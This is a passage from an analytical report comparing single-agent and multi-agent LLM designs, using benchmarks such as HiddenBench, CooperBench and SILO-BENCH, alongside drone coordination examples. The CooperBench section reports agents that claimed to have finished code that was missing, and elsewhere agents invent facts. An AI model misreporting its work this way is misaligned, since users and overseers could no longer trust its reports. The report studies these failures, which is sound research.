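Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with long waits and shortened them over 12 attempts, while GPT-5.1 chose good waits from the start. Qwen3-next waited 60 seconds every time, which suited all three tasks well enough for a competitive score. The first two models' improvement is only modest evidence of learning, because their instructions were to start with a cautious wait and then reduce it.

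### Agreeing on what to do in silence

Agents can make themselves easier to predict by announcing their plans. Before flying behind the ridge, South might announce that it will follow the east bank north until 10:20 and then return to the bridge. This plan stays useful much longer than a report of South's position, which is out of date within seconds. The others don't need a trained model to predict South's position, as long as South keeps to its plan or leaves it only according to a rule the others know.

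Gao and colleagues tested CoDe, which infers long-term intentions by predicting future actions. It scored below CDCMA on every task, but they had to rebuild it themselves, so its low scores are weak evidence against using intentions.

A fallback rule covers communication failures. An American pilot who loses radio contact in cloud normally keeps to the route that air traffic control last assigned. Controllers know the rule, so they can predict the aircraft's path and move others out of its way. In Dec-POMDP terms, the rule is a small part of a joint policy agreed in advance.

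A rule triggered by silence can cause inconsistent views, because a link may fail in only one direction. If North stops hearing South while South still hears North, North will apply the fallback rule and South will not. A safe rule must therefore work even if only some agents apply it. Giving each drone its own emergency altitude meets this condition if the other drones always stay out of it. Rules based on time avoid the problem, since drones with accurate clocks can all return at 10:20 without first agreeing that a link has failed.

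### When the world departs from the model

Every form of prediction relies on some regularity, and predictions based on the wrong one can do harm, as the example of the two flooded roads shows. Suppose the drones still plan for an 80% chance that a road stays as it was, but the water now rises and falls so fast that the chance is only 20%. The rules that got 68% of ambulances through now get only 23% through. If the drones ignored each other's reports and only North ever called, 50% would get through, so using the reports with the wrong model is worse than ignoring them, even though they are as accurate as before.

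The experiments on learned methods mostly test unfamiliar delays, which are easier to handle than an unfamiliar world. When Gao and colleagues trained agents on their easiest delays and tested them on the hardest, CDCMA lost 0.23 points of reward in Cooperative Navigation, while CoDe lost 0.91. But the landmarks and the rules of movement worked as they had in training. Karakasis and Saad's drones explored new maps, but the obstacles came from the same random process as in training.

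Prediction can also fail when nothing unexpected happens, because small errors build up. In Predator Prey, where the longest delay was five steps, agents that predicted ten steps ahead did worse than agents that predicted five. In the hardest StarCraft battle, Echo's win rate fell from 94.1% without delay to 19.5% with a six-step delay, although the agents had trained with delays of up to six steps.

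Some events cannot be predicted from the data. Nothing on the 9:50 map indicates that a tree will fall across the valley road five minutes later, so any reasonable forecast from that map would show the road as open. If all three drones use the same model, they will make the same mistake.

An agent can limit the damage by keeping forecasts separate from observations, as Karakasis and Saad do with their map, and by checking old forecasts against reports that arrive late. If Middle receives North's 10:00 position a minute late and finds that its forecast was 200 metres out, it has reason to distrust its current forecast too and can switch to a fallback rule. The check has to wait for the reports, so South cannot test its forecast of the valley road until 10:06.

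## The case for keeping decisions in one place

Agents may predict one another wrongly or interpret shared data differently. A designer can avoid both problems by letting only one agent make decisions. That agent may do all the work itself or act as an orchestrator, using other agents to gather information and carry out instructions. Either way, every decision is based on a single picture of the situation, so no two decisions can rest on contradictory pictures.

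### Decisions that nobody announces

In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) argues for a single agent. Yan co-founded Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin. The essay's main example is a group of LLM agents that must copy Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. An orchestrator asks one agent for the background and another for the bird. The background agent misunderstands and produces scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros., while the bird agent makes a bird that moves wrongly. A final agent then has to combine the two.

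Giving both agents the original request helps only partly. The orchestrator may have reached its plan through a long conversation and several tool calls, and any detail from them could affect what the subtasks mean. Yan therefore wants agents to share their full records as well as their messages. Even then, the bird and the background may clash, because every action involves small, unstated decisions, such as how thick to draw an outline, and neither agent sees what the other is making.

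Such decisions are a problem for most of the other remedies too. Agents put in a shared log only what they think is worth recording, and a version check can detect that a file has changed but not that two drawings don't match.

Yan's solution is one agent that works through the task in sequence, with the record of everything it has done in its context window. If the record grows too long, another model condenses it to the main events and decisions, which Yan admits is hard to get right. The condensed record is in effect a message from the agent to its later self, and like a message between two agents, it can leave out something important.

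The essay contains no measurements, but it gives an example from practice. In 2024, many programming tools had a large model describe a change in words and a small model carry it out. The small model often misread descriptions that were slightly ambiguous, and now a single model more often does both jobs.

### One writer with several advisers

Ten months later, in *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) accepted groups in which several agents contribute ideas but only one makes changes. Yan still rejects groups in which all the agents write at the same time.

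Cognition's main example is a second agent that reviews Devin's code. It finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58% of them severe. The review works best when the reviewer has seen none of Devin's earlier work, which is surprising given the advice to share everything. Yan explains that a fresh reader can question what the programmer took for granted. The reviewer also starts with a short context, and models make worse decisions as their context grows, an effect known as context rot. The two agents deliberately work from different information, but only Devin, which knows the user's instructions, decides which findings to act on.

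These are the company's own figures, and they don't include a comparison showing how many of the bugs Devin would have found by rechecking its work.

Cognition had less success when a cheaper model did the work and could query a stronger one. The cheaper model was poor at identifying when to query the stronger model and what to include in the query. Pairs of strong models did better.

Devin can also divide a large job among "child" agents. At first, the managing agent gave overly detailed instructions about code it had little information on, and it treated the children as if they had access to everything it did. The children did not pass on discoveries that the others needed. Yan reports that each fault took dedicated work to fix and that the company is still improving on all of them.

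### Anthropic's opposite experience

The day after Yan's first essay, Anthropic published *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), which describes a system that does divide its work. A lead agent plans how to answer a question, saves the plan outside its context window and starts three to five subagents at once. Each subagent searches with its own context window and returns a summary of what it found. The lead agent combines the summaries and decides whether to search further.

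On an internal test, Anthropic compared one Claude Opus 4 agent working alone with a multi-agent system in which Opus 4 led and Claude Sonnet 4 ran the subagents. The multi-agent system did 90.2% better. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided the companies among its subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed. Working in parallel also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

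Anthropic attributes the gain mainly to the number of tokens the agents process. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a group about 15 times as many, so a group uses nearly four times as many as one agent. The 90.2% gain is therefore not evidence that a group would beat a single agent given the same number of tokens. But a single agent may be unable to use that many, because its context window fills up.

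The two companies agree more than the titles of their articles suggest. Anthropic also considered groups of agents a poor choice for tasks in which the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, which in 2025 it said included most programming. Its subagents also misread vague instructions. When the lead agent asked for research on the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

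In Anthropic's design, too, the lead agent alone decides what else to look for and how to combine the findings. If two subagents return contradictory figures, the lead agent can compare them before any agent acts on either.

### Why passing a message on cannot add information

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, give the formal version of the single-agent argument. Let H be the evidence an agent has, and let V(H) be the lowest average loss that any way of deciding could achieve with it. If the agent writes a message M using only H, and perhaps some random choices, then

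V(M) ≥ V(H)

Anyone who has H could write the message and then do whatever its receiver would do. Likewise, one decider with all the evidence in a network could imitate every agent in turn, so the network cannot do better on average than the best single decider with the same evidence.

Suppose North inspects the valley road every morning. On half the mornings, the road is 90% likely to be open given what North finds, and on the other half it is 60% likely. An ambulance takes 10 minutes by the valley road if the road is open and 40 if it has to turn back. A mountain road always takes 15.

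| What the planner knows | Average time by the valley | Time by the mountain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% likely to be open | 13 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 60% likely to be open | 22 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Only that it is "probably open" (75% on average) | 17.5 minutes | 15 minutes |

A planner with North's evidence picks the better road each morning and averages 14 minutes. If North instead sends a vague "probably open" every time, the planner always takes the mountain road and averages 15. A short message does no harm, though, if it keeps the information the decision depends on. If North knew how long each route takes, it could send just "take the valley" or "avoid the valley", and the planner would still average 14 minutes.

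Ao and colleagues also measure the loss as information. If the decider's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer, Y, then the loss from a message M is I(Y; H | M), the information about Y that H contains and M omits. North's vague message omits about 0.09 bits. When agents pass a message down a chain, these losses add up, and a later agent without evidence of its own can't restore what an earlier one left out. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), an account of a session with Yan, compares this to the game of telephone.

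The theorem assumes an ideal decider with all the evidence, unlimited attention and no deadline. Real agents lack these advantages, so working in a group can still help them. Agents that work in parallel finish sooner. Several context windows can hold more text than one, and each can stay short enough for the model to use well. A separate check also helps if it brings in new evidence, for example by running a program. An agent that only rereads the same text would not help an ideal decider. Devin's reviewer works from code that Devin could also read, so it probably helps because real models are not ideal deciders.

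Ao and colleagues tested these ideas on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each, where guessing would score 25%. GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7% correctly on its own, but relays of two, three and five agents scored 41.2%, 43.5% and 22.5%. An agent could have forwarded each question word for word, so these results show how much accuracy a bad relay can lose, but dividing work need not lose that much. A three-agent relay that used probabilities for the answers reached 75.2%, which suggests that the form of the messages caused much of the loss. On questions about an artificial body of facts, new information from a lookup tool raised accuracy from 24.3% to 82.7%.

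### Five arrangements compared

Ao and colleagues warn that a comparison cannot isolate the effect of dividing the work if the group also has more information. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to keep conditions equal. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in five arrangements:

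- Single: one agent does everything.
- Independent: three agents work without contact, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- Centralized: an orchestrator directs three agents for up to five rounds and checks their results.
- Decentralized: three agents debate for three rounds and try to agree.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs agents that can also send each other some messages.

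All arrangements had the same tools and instructions, and the reasoning budget averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt. The researchers ran 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. The table shows average success rates for three of the arrangements.

| Benchmark and task | Single | Independent | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent: questions for a financial analyst | 35% | 55% | 63% |
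| BrowseComp-Plus: finding facts across websites | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Workbench: office tasks such as email and scheduling | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing reported software faults | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench: tasks on a computer's command line | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| PlanCraft: making objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Debating agents had the highest scores on Workbench (66%) and BrowseComp-Plus (35%). Every kind of group scored higher than the single agent on the finance questions and lower on PlanCraft and SWE-bench Verified. Averaged over all benchmarks, groups did 0.3% worse than a single agent.

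The finance questions are easy to divide among agents. One agent can read the news while others study official filings and the company's operations, and an orchestrator can then combine their findings. To build a wall in PlanCraft, an agent looks up the recipe, places the stones and crafts the wall. Centralized groups assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Their messages used up tokens the agents needed for reasoning.

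The study's small budget limits its relevance to large jobs. Anthropic's lead agent has a context window of 200,000 tokens, about 40 times the average budget in the study, and Anthropic recommends groups for work that exceeds even that. Single agents and centralized groups also seem to have had different total budgets. Their overall success rates were almost the same, but single agents achieved 3.1 times as many successes per token, so the groups must have used about three times as many tokens, perhaps because the reasoning budget excluded messages.

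Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents bring little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They get this threshold by solving 0.040 − 0.236s = 0, where s is the single agent's success rate in standard deviations from the average. The solution is s = 0.17, or a success rate of about 45%. The rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

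The threshold is less certain than Kim and colleagues suggest. The estimate of 0.040 is not clearly different from zero, and the estimate of 0.236 loses statistical significance (p = 0.105) once the analysis allows for similarities among results from the same benchmark. They call the threshold their most robust finding, but the coefficient they cite as confirmation shows only that systems do better on tasks that a single agent already does well.

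Other experiments found that groups still did better when single agents scored well above 45%. Single agents scored between 53% and 82% in the studies by Mao and colleagues and by Geng and Neubig, although Geng and Neubig's groups cost more. The threshold may therefore depend on keeping the budget fixed and on how the agents coordinate.

Kim and colleagues' full statistical model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations they had held back to test it. But it was wrong for all three newer AI models on BrowseComp-Plus, where it predicted each time that the hybrid arrangement would be best. With those models, the best groups beat the single agent by 3 to 14 percentage points.

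### What the error-amplification factors measure

Kim and colleagues also report how much each arrangement amplifies errors, using two measures that are easy to confuse. The task-level factor compares how often a group and a single agent fail:

task-level factor = (1 − group's success rate)/(1 − single agent's success rate)

The overall success rates were 46.6% for a single agent, 37.0% for independent agents and 46.3% for centralized groups. Independent agents therefore failed 0.630/0.534 = 1.18 times as often as a single agent, and centralized groups 0.537/0.534 = 1.01 times as often. Kim and colleagues put the typical range of this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3, but it varies much more across individual benchmarks. Independent agents failed 1.9 times as often as a single agent on PlanCraft, while centralized groups failed 0.57 times as often on the finance questions.

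The trace-level factor is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' records. With a single agent set at 1, the factor is 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for debating agents, 5.1 for hybrid groups and 4.4 for centralized groups. It does not measure how many more wrong answers a group gave. A single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so no group could fail twice as often.

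The figure of 17.2 is hard to interpret even as a measure of extra work, because independent agents do not coordinate and Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures among them. The factor also had no significant effect on success once they accounted for their other measures. They attribute the differences between arrangements mainly to coordination overhead.

The rates of specific mistakes are better evidence that checking helps. Factual errors fell by an average of 22.7% in groups with an orchestrator or a debate, and rose by 4.6% among independent agents. Agents overlooked something already established at a rate of 8.3% in centralized groups, 11.2% in debates and 24.1% among independent agents. Debating agents got most of this benefit without a single decider, so much of it probably comes from agents checking one another's work rather than from one agent making the final decision.

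### When the decider is busy, wrong or late

The orchestrator receives every report, so it is the agent most likely to fall behind, as Cursor found with the agent that merged all the workers' changes. Such a bottleneck can also form when the designer didn't choose a central agent, since some agents in Silo-Bench made themselves leaders.

Anthropic's lead agent waits for each set of subagents to finish before it continues. This simplifies coordination, but one slow subagent can hold up the whole system, and the lead agent can't redirect a subagent that has gone wrong. Letting the subagents run freely would remove the wait but bring back the inconsistent state that a single decision-maker was supposed to prevent.

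A lead agent that makes all the decisions is also a single point of failure. Anthropic's system can resume from saved progress after a crash, but this does not help if the lead agent misunderstands the question and misdirects every subagent. How far such an error spreads depends partly on how the agents are connected. The lead agent also relies on the quality of the reports it receives. In a small test by Kim and colleagues, a weak lead agent with strong subagents did slightly better than a strong one with weak subagents in all three model families.

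Distance causes a further problem, because the decider may have older information than the agent on the spot. Suppose a drone flying at 10 metres a second sees a cable ahead. If its message takes one second to arrive, a central LLM agent takes 40 seconds to decide and the reply takes another second, the drone will have flown 420 metres before it receives an instruction. The theorem about messages does not support deciding centrally here, because it assumes that the single decider has all the evidence when it decides, and the centre does not yet have the drone's evidence.

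### Which tasks suit one decider

Having one agent make all the decisions works well when each step depends on the one before, or when many small choices must be consistent, as long as the material fits in one context window. PlanCraft and the design of a small game are examples. Other agents can still look things up or review the result.

Anthropic's approach suits broad searches that split into separate questions, especially when the material is too large for one context window and the answer is worth the extra cost. The findings still need to be combined, and giving that job to one agent has little downside because the others only read.

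For machines that move, where to make a decision depends on how long it can wait. A drone has to avoid a cable by itself because it cannot wait for instructions. Choosing the ambulance's route can take a minute and affects every vehicle, so one planner can compare the reports and choose, provided it checks how old they are.

Programming is the disputed case. Yan's rule allows only one writer, but Geng and Neubig improved results with several, as did Mao and colleagues. Yan argues that large demonstrations, such as the web browser that Cursor's agents built, have a simple test of success, which most real software lacks. Automatic tests can find a call to a missing function no matter which agent wrote it. In the Flappy Bird copy, tests could confirm that the bird flies and hits the pipes, but someone would still have to judge whether the bird and the background look like they belong to the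 same game.

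## Whether agents lack information or fail to use it

A shared log, a selective gossip rule and a version check all help agents get the facts they need, but they help much less if an agent already has a fact and ignores it. When a group fails even though its members together have enough information, there are three possible explanations. A needed fact may have been lost or delayed on its way. The agent that had the fact may not have shared it because nobody asked. Or another agent may have received the fact and not used it.

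A better communication link helps only when facts are lost or late. In the experiments below, messages arrived reliably, so failures mostly occurred because agents didn't mention facts or didn't use the ones they had. Which problem is more common seems to depend on whether an agent can tell that something is missing.

### Facts that nobody mentions

Since 1985, psychologists have studied unshared facts with a design called the hidden profile. The facts that every group member has favour a wrong answer, while the facts that point to the right one are divided among the members. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, which uses this design in 65 decisions for groups of LLM agents.

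In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. They all have the same basic facts. West City lies across a bridge and has hotels with supplies. East Town lies beyond a tunnel and offers shelter and volunteers. North Hill has a school without much privacy, and a mudslide blocks its walking trails, though there is also a driveway. Each agent has one further fact:

| Agent | Fact that only this agent has |
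|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the level of the bridge |
| 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel |
| 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck |

The first two facts together mean the bridge to West City will flood. The other two suggest the tunnel to East Town is blocked. That leaves North Hill, reached by the driveway. But no single fact clearly rules out a destination, and a supply truck on its way to the tunnel may even seem to favor East Town. So an agent has little reason to think its own fact is worth mentioning, and the researchers did not tell the agents that their information differed.

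Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks, adapted five from studies of people and had GPT-4.1 generate 200 more, of which they kept 57. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the facts, and at most 20% of the time when given only their own share. This selection ensured that agents would do badly before they talked, but did not determine how much talking would help.

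The researchers then tested 15 models. A single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time, while groups with the facts divided among their agents were right 30.1% of the time, even after a discussion.

To find out where the discussions failed, Li and colleagues put all of each agent's information into its first message in 18 of the tasks. In a separate test, they added an agent to summarise the discussion after each round.

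| Condition | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussion with summaries | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Every agent reveals everything first | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Once the agents had all the facts, they nearly always used them correctly, so the main problem in these tasks was that agents did not mention their facts. The improvement is probably smaller than the table suggests, because the figures for ordinary discussion look too low. Of these 18 tasks, 15 were a random sample from the full set of 65, on which Gemini-2.5-Flash averaged 55.0%. But scores above 90% would be convincing even if the figures for ordinary discussion were higher.

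People have the same weakness. On the three tasks that Li and colleagues wrote, discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, while fully informed people reached 60.4%. GPT-4.1 scored 0.8% before discussion, 23.3% after it and 73.3% when fully informed.

Longer discussions did not solve the problem. GPT-4.1 did best with 15 rounds and worse with 20. Discussion also helped larger groups less, raising accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although only five tasks used groups of seven.

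### Gaps that agents can see

In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used problems in which an agent can easily tell what to ask for, much as an agent with half a map can see which squares are blank. They gave each of two agents half of the information, let them exchange messages and scored their joint answer from 0 to 1. The study covered 32 tasks and 11 models, with 50 attempts at each task. They also gave both halves to a single agent, in the same form as the pair received.

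| Type of task | One agent, whole problem | One agent, both halves | Two agents, one half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding paths, as in a maze | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Questions about relationships, as in a family tree | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Satisfying constraints, as in scheduling | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

A single agent could combine the halves with little loss, so the models were capable of the reasoning. At least 80% of the loss in each type of task appeared only when two agents had to work together by exchanging messages.

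Sun and colleagues identify four stages at which such conversations fail:

- Grounding means basing every claim on something that one of the agents can see. A Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent swapped rows and columns when it listed the walls on a street map, and the pair then planned a route using walls that did not exist.
- Querying means asking the partner for a specific fact. Two GPT-4o-mini agents with a logic puzzle took turns announcing clues but never asked for one. They got 1 of 12 entries right.
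- Integration means writing down the combined picture before deciding. Two DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents in a maze agreed on the first step and ended the conversation without combining their maps.
- Re-derivation means working through a proposed answer again before accepting it. Another DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent drew a combined map, proposed a route through a square that the map showed as a wall, and ended the conversation in the same message.

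When an agent fails to query, a fact stays unshared, but an agent that fails to integrate or re-derive doesn't use facts that are available to it. Grounding failures fit none of the three explanations, because the agent receives a false fact instead of a true one.

A language model labeled which stages each conversation had completed, and its labels agreed moderately to substantially with those of human experts. Of the failed conversations, 67% lacked at least two stages and 13.9% lacked only querying, the stage most often missing on its own. Unasked questions alone therefore explain only a small share of these failures.

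### Facts that arrive and go unused

Programming gives agents more chances to misuse what they have heard, because they must act on it over many steps. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks. Each agent in a pair had to add a different feature to the same program. The features were compatible but usually affected overlapping code. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time. When both had finished, software merged their changes and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent added both features.

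| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

Some agents spent up to 20% of their steps on communication. The messages reduced conflicts between edits, but pairs that could communicate succeeded only about as often as pairs that could not.

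Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failures to find their causes. In 42% of them, an agent had clearly described its work, but its partner proceeded as if that work did not exist. In one case, agent A announced that it would call a function that B was writing, and B said exactly where it would insert the code. A then edited the file as if B's code would not be there. In another 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. One reported that it had finished adding a check to the program, but the code was missing from the merged version. Poor communication, such as leaving a direct question unanswered, caused the remaining 26%.

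These percentages are rough because assigning a cause to each failure required judgment and there were only 50 cases. With a sample that small, the true share of ignored information could easily be anywhere from 28% to 56%. Still, the result differs clearly from that of HiddenBench, where agents used nearly everything they heard. A HiddenBench agent has to remember a few sentences until it votes, while a programming agent has to work out how its partner's plan affects code it has not yet written.

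The experiment's design probably made the loss larger. Neither agent could run the merged program, so they could not find and repair faults in their combined work. In Geng and Neubig's groups, which did better than single agents, each engineer had to resolve conflicts with the main version.

In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided the data for 30 computing problems among groups of 2 to 100 agents. They tested three models and three ways of communicating, for a total of 1,620 runs. Problems at the easiest level, such as finding the largest number in a list, only require agents to pool simple results. In problems at the hardest level, such as sorting the whole list, any agent's data may affect every part of the answer.

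On the easiest level, DeepSeek-V3.1 agents gave the exact answer 62.0% of the time but scored 88.0% for partial correctness, which at this level counts answers close to the truth. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents had collected nearly all the information but failed to combine it. The scores do not show this, because an agent that averages the numbers from 95 of 100 agents will often come close without having received the other five reports.

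The logs are better evidence. Liu and colleagues classified about 300 runs, roughly half of them successful, and a run could have more than one kind of error:

- In 37% of runs, an agent submitted its answer before it had heard from enough of the others. One had data from only 28 of 100 agents.
- In 30%, agents submitted different answers. One group of 100 gave 12 answers to the same problem.
- In 29%, an agent had received all the data and still calculated wrongly. One answered 619 when the correct total was 620.

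An agent that submits early is missing information, but a faster link might not help, since the agent could have waited. If an agent has complete data and still calculates wrongly, it has clearly failed to use the information.

A shared store did not solve these problems. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded in 40% of cases when agents broadcast their messages and in 32% when they used shared files. The other two models did slightly better with files than with broadcasts, but best with messages sent to particular agents.

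Some groups also developed a leader, which Liu and colleagues define as an agent that received more than 1.5 times the average number of messages. At the hardest level, groups with a leader never succeeded, while groups without one succeeded 33.3% of the time. Liu and colleagues think the leaders had too much data to process, which is plausible, but the figures show only a correlation. DeepSeek-V3.1 never solved five of the ten hardest problems, whichever way its agents communicated. If leaders mostly emerged on those problems, groups with a leader would fail more often even if leaders made no difference. On an easier problem, five agents sent their results to one member, which calculated the average and sent it back. All five answered correctly within four rounds.

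### Making agents tell, ask and check

If agents keep useful facts to themselves, a designer can require them to share. Li and colleagues tested a short protocol that does not mention that the agents' information differs. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarises the best evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. On the same 18 tasks as before, accuracy reached 80.0% with GPT-4.1, 72.7% with Gemini-2.5-Flash and 74.3% with the smaller Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.

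Merely telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything was less effective, raising accuracy on three tasks from 23.3% to 46.7%. Telling one of four agents to argue against the others had a similar effect on GPT-4.1, but it cut the accuracy of Gemini-2.5-Flash from 88.9% to 30.6%. Apparently, forced disagreement can do more harm than good in a group that already shares its facts.

Each agent in these tasks has only a few facts, so it can easily share them all. Agents with long records would have to choose what to share, so they would again face the difficulty of judging what others need.

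Sun and colleagues wrote an instruction for each of their four stages. Agents had to give the source of every figure, ask their partner a specific question in their second message, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and recalculate their partner's answer before the conversation ended. The researchers then removed one instruction at a time.

| Instructions given | Share of the gap between pairs and single agents closed |
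|---|---|
| All four | 38% |
| All except giving sources | 28% |
| All except asking a question | 18% |
| All except combining the facts | 36% |
| All except recalculating | 10% |

Each percentage has a margin of error of 13 to 15 points. Removing the instruction to recalculate caused the largest drop, so checking an answer may matter as much as asking for facts. Recalculating mattered most in path problems, while asking questions mattered most in constraint problems, where an agent often needs a particular limit that only its partner can see.

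The overall benefit is less certain because Sun and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.079 in one part of the paper and 0.037 (from 0.402 to 0.439) in another. The starting score of 0.402 is well below the average of about 0.62 for pairs across all 11 models, which suggests that the researchers tested the instructions mainly on weaker models.

Fixed instructions apply whether or not a discussion needs them. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, use software that adapts to the discussion. After every message it does the following:

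1. It asks each agent how likely each option is to be right.
2. It measures the group's uncertainty and disagreement, the length of the discussion, and how much of the last message was new or repeated.
3. It chooses whether to have an agent challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, offer a new fact or share what it has when it has said little so far.
4. It gives a challenge or a request for an explanation to the agent that disagrees most with the group, and a request for facts to the agent that has spoken least.

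The software also checks for premature agreement. It calculates a score by multiplying the group's average belief in the leading option, p, by 1 − G, where G is the amount of new evidence in the last message on a scale from 0 to 1. The score counts only early in the discussion, and only if p is above 0.7 and G is below 0.3. For example, if the four agents are 80% sure of West City after a message that mostly repeats that its hotels have supplies, and G is 0.1, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the software prompts an agent to challenge the choice. The simplest version follows fixed rules and allows a vote only after a minimum number of rounds, when belief in one option is strong, disagreement is low and there is no sign of premature agreement.

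Babu and colleagues add a statistical check on the software's choices. In a set of trial discussions, they try every possible request at each round and record how far the chosen one fell short of the best. With n trials and an accepted error rate α, the limit for that round is the k-th smallest shortfall, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 19 trials and α = 0.1, k is 18. In a new discussion of the same kind, the shortfall of the software's choice will be no larger than the 18th smallest shortfall from the trials at least 90% of the time. If it is larger, the software replaces the choice with a better request. The guarantee applies to the software's own score for the discussion, not to whether the group's answer is right. Trying every request also requires generating several messages for each one the agents keep.

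With the fixed rules, groups averaged 83% on HiddenBench across 12 models, compared with 26% when agents spoke in turn. They also did better than fully informed agents, which averaged 70%. However, the fully informed agents voted without discussion, so the groups had more opportunity to reason and also received the facts differently. The groups may also have faced different tasks, since every Consilience score matches a whole number out of 45 tasks, while the scores for agents speaking in turn fit the full set of 65.

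A language model that chose the requests averaged 80% accuracy whether or not it could also end the discussion. Babu and colleagues say that early stopping helps small models, but with it the smallest one, Qwen3-0.6B, fell from 33% to 22%. Accuracy dropped most when the researchers removed the request that draws facts from agents that have said little. This fits the result of forced disclosure, since in both cases the gain came from getting agents to share facts.

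### Whether stronger models lose less

If better models coordinate better, these failures may disappear without special protocols. Sun and colleagues report that the loss from working in pairs shrinks steadily as models become more capable. The weakest models lost about half their score, while GPT-5 scored 0.99 alone and 0.93 in pairs. The trend may look steadier than it is because the researchers ranked the models by the size of their losses and gave no separate measure of capability, but the difference between GPT-5 and the weakest models is too large to dismiss.

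The results on HiddenBench were different. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, scoring 67.1% after discussion, while GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had the largest gap, scoring 75 percentage points lower after discussion than with full information. Li and colleagues conclude that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicts how well it does in a group.

The two studies measure loss differently, since Sun and colleagues divide it by a single agent's score. Their results still conflict when that measure is applied to the HiddenBench scores that Babu and colleagues report for agents speaking in turn. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest of their 12 models with full information, lost 55% of its score, while Qwen3-0.6B, one of the weakest, lost 48%. Stronger models tended to score higher after discussion, but the share of their full-information score that they kept did not rise steadily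 with strength.

The difference between the two sets of results is unlikely to come only from the choice of models, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro appears in both. Two copies of it did better than one on the constraint problems that Sun and colleagues used, but on HiddenBench it scored less than half of what it scored with full information.

A more likely reason is that a capable model can ask for missing information when it can see that something is missing. A blank square on a map shows an agent what to request, but nothing in the evacuation task shows that a fact is missing. Telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised their accuracy only from 23.3% to 36.7%, so awareness of a gap is not enough for every model. Running the same tasks with and without markers for missing facts would test this explanation directly. If the markers helped strong models more than weak ones, that would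 explain most of the conflict.

The newest models in the main results of these five studies are DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash, both released in 2026. Those results do not include Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Mao and colleagues tested both of those models but gave every agent the whole assignment, so their results do not show whether these newer models would mention a fact that only one agent has.

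### Misalignment without stale reads

MAST is a taxonomy of failures in groups of LLM agents. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, describe it as 14 kinds of failure in three categories: specification issues, inter-agent misalignment and verification failures. Yang and colleagues blame concurrency for many of these failures. Inter-agent misalignment could include both stale reads and cases in which an agent ignores an up-to-date message.

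Agents can be misaligned even when none of them has read stale information. In HiddenBench and *The Collaboration Tax*, the facts stayed the same throughout the discussion, so no agent's copy could become outdated. Agents still withheld or invented facts and accepted wrong answers, and a version check would not have detected these problems.

The evidence from programming tasks is less clear. Khatua and colleagues linked only 1.3% of the symptoms of failure to an agent working from an outdated description of how two parts of the program should connect. Duplicated work made up 33% and incompatible designs 30%. Some of these failures could also fit the concurrency view, since neither agent could see the other's changes. But messages between agents reduced conflicts between their edits without making pairs more successful, so preventing those conflicts was not enough.

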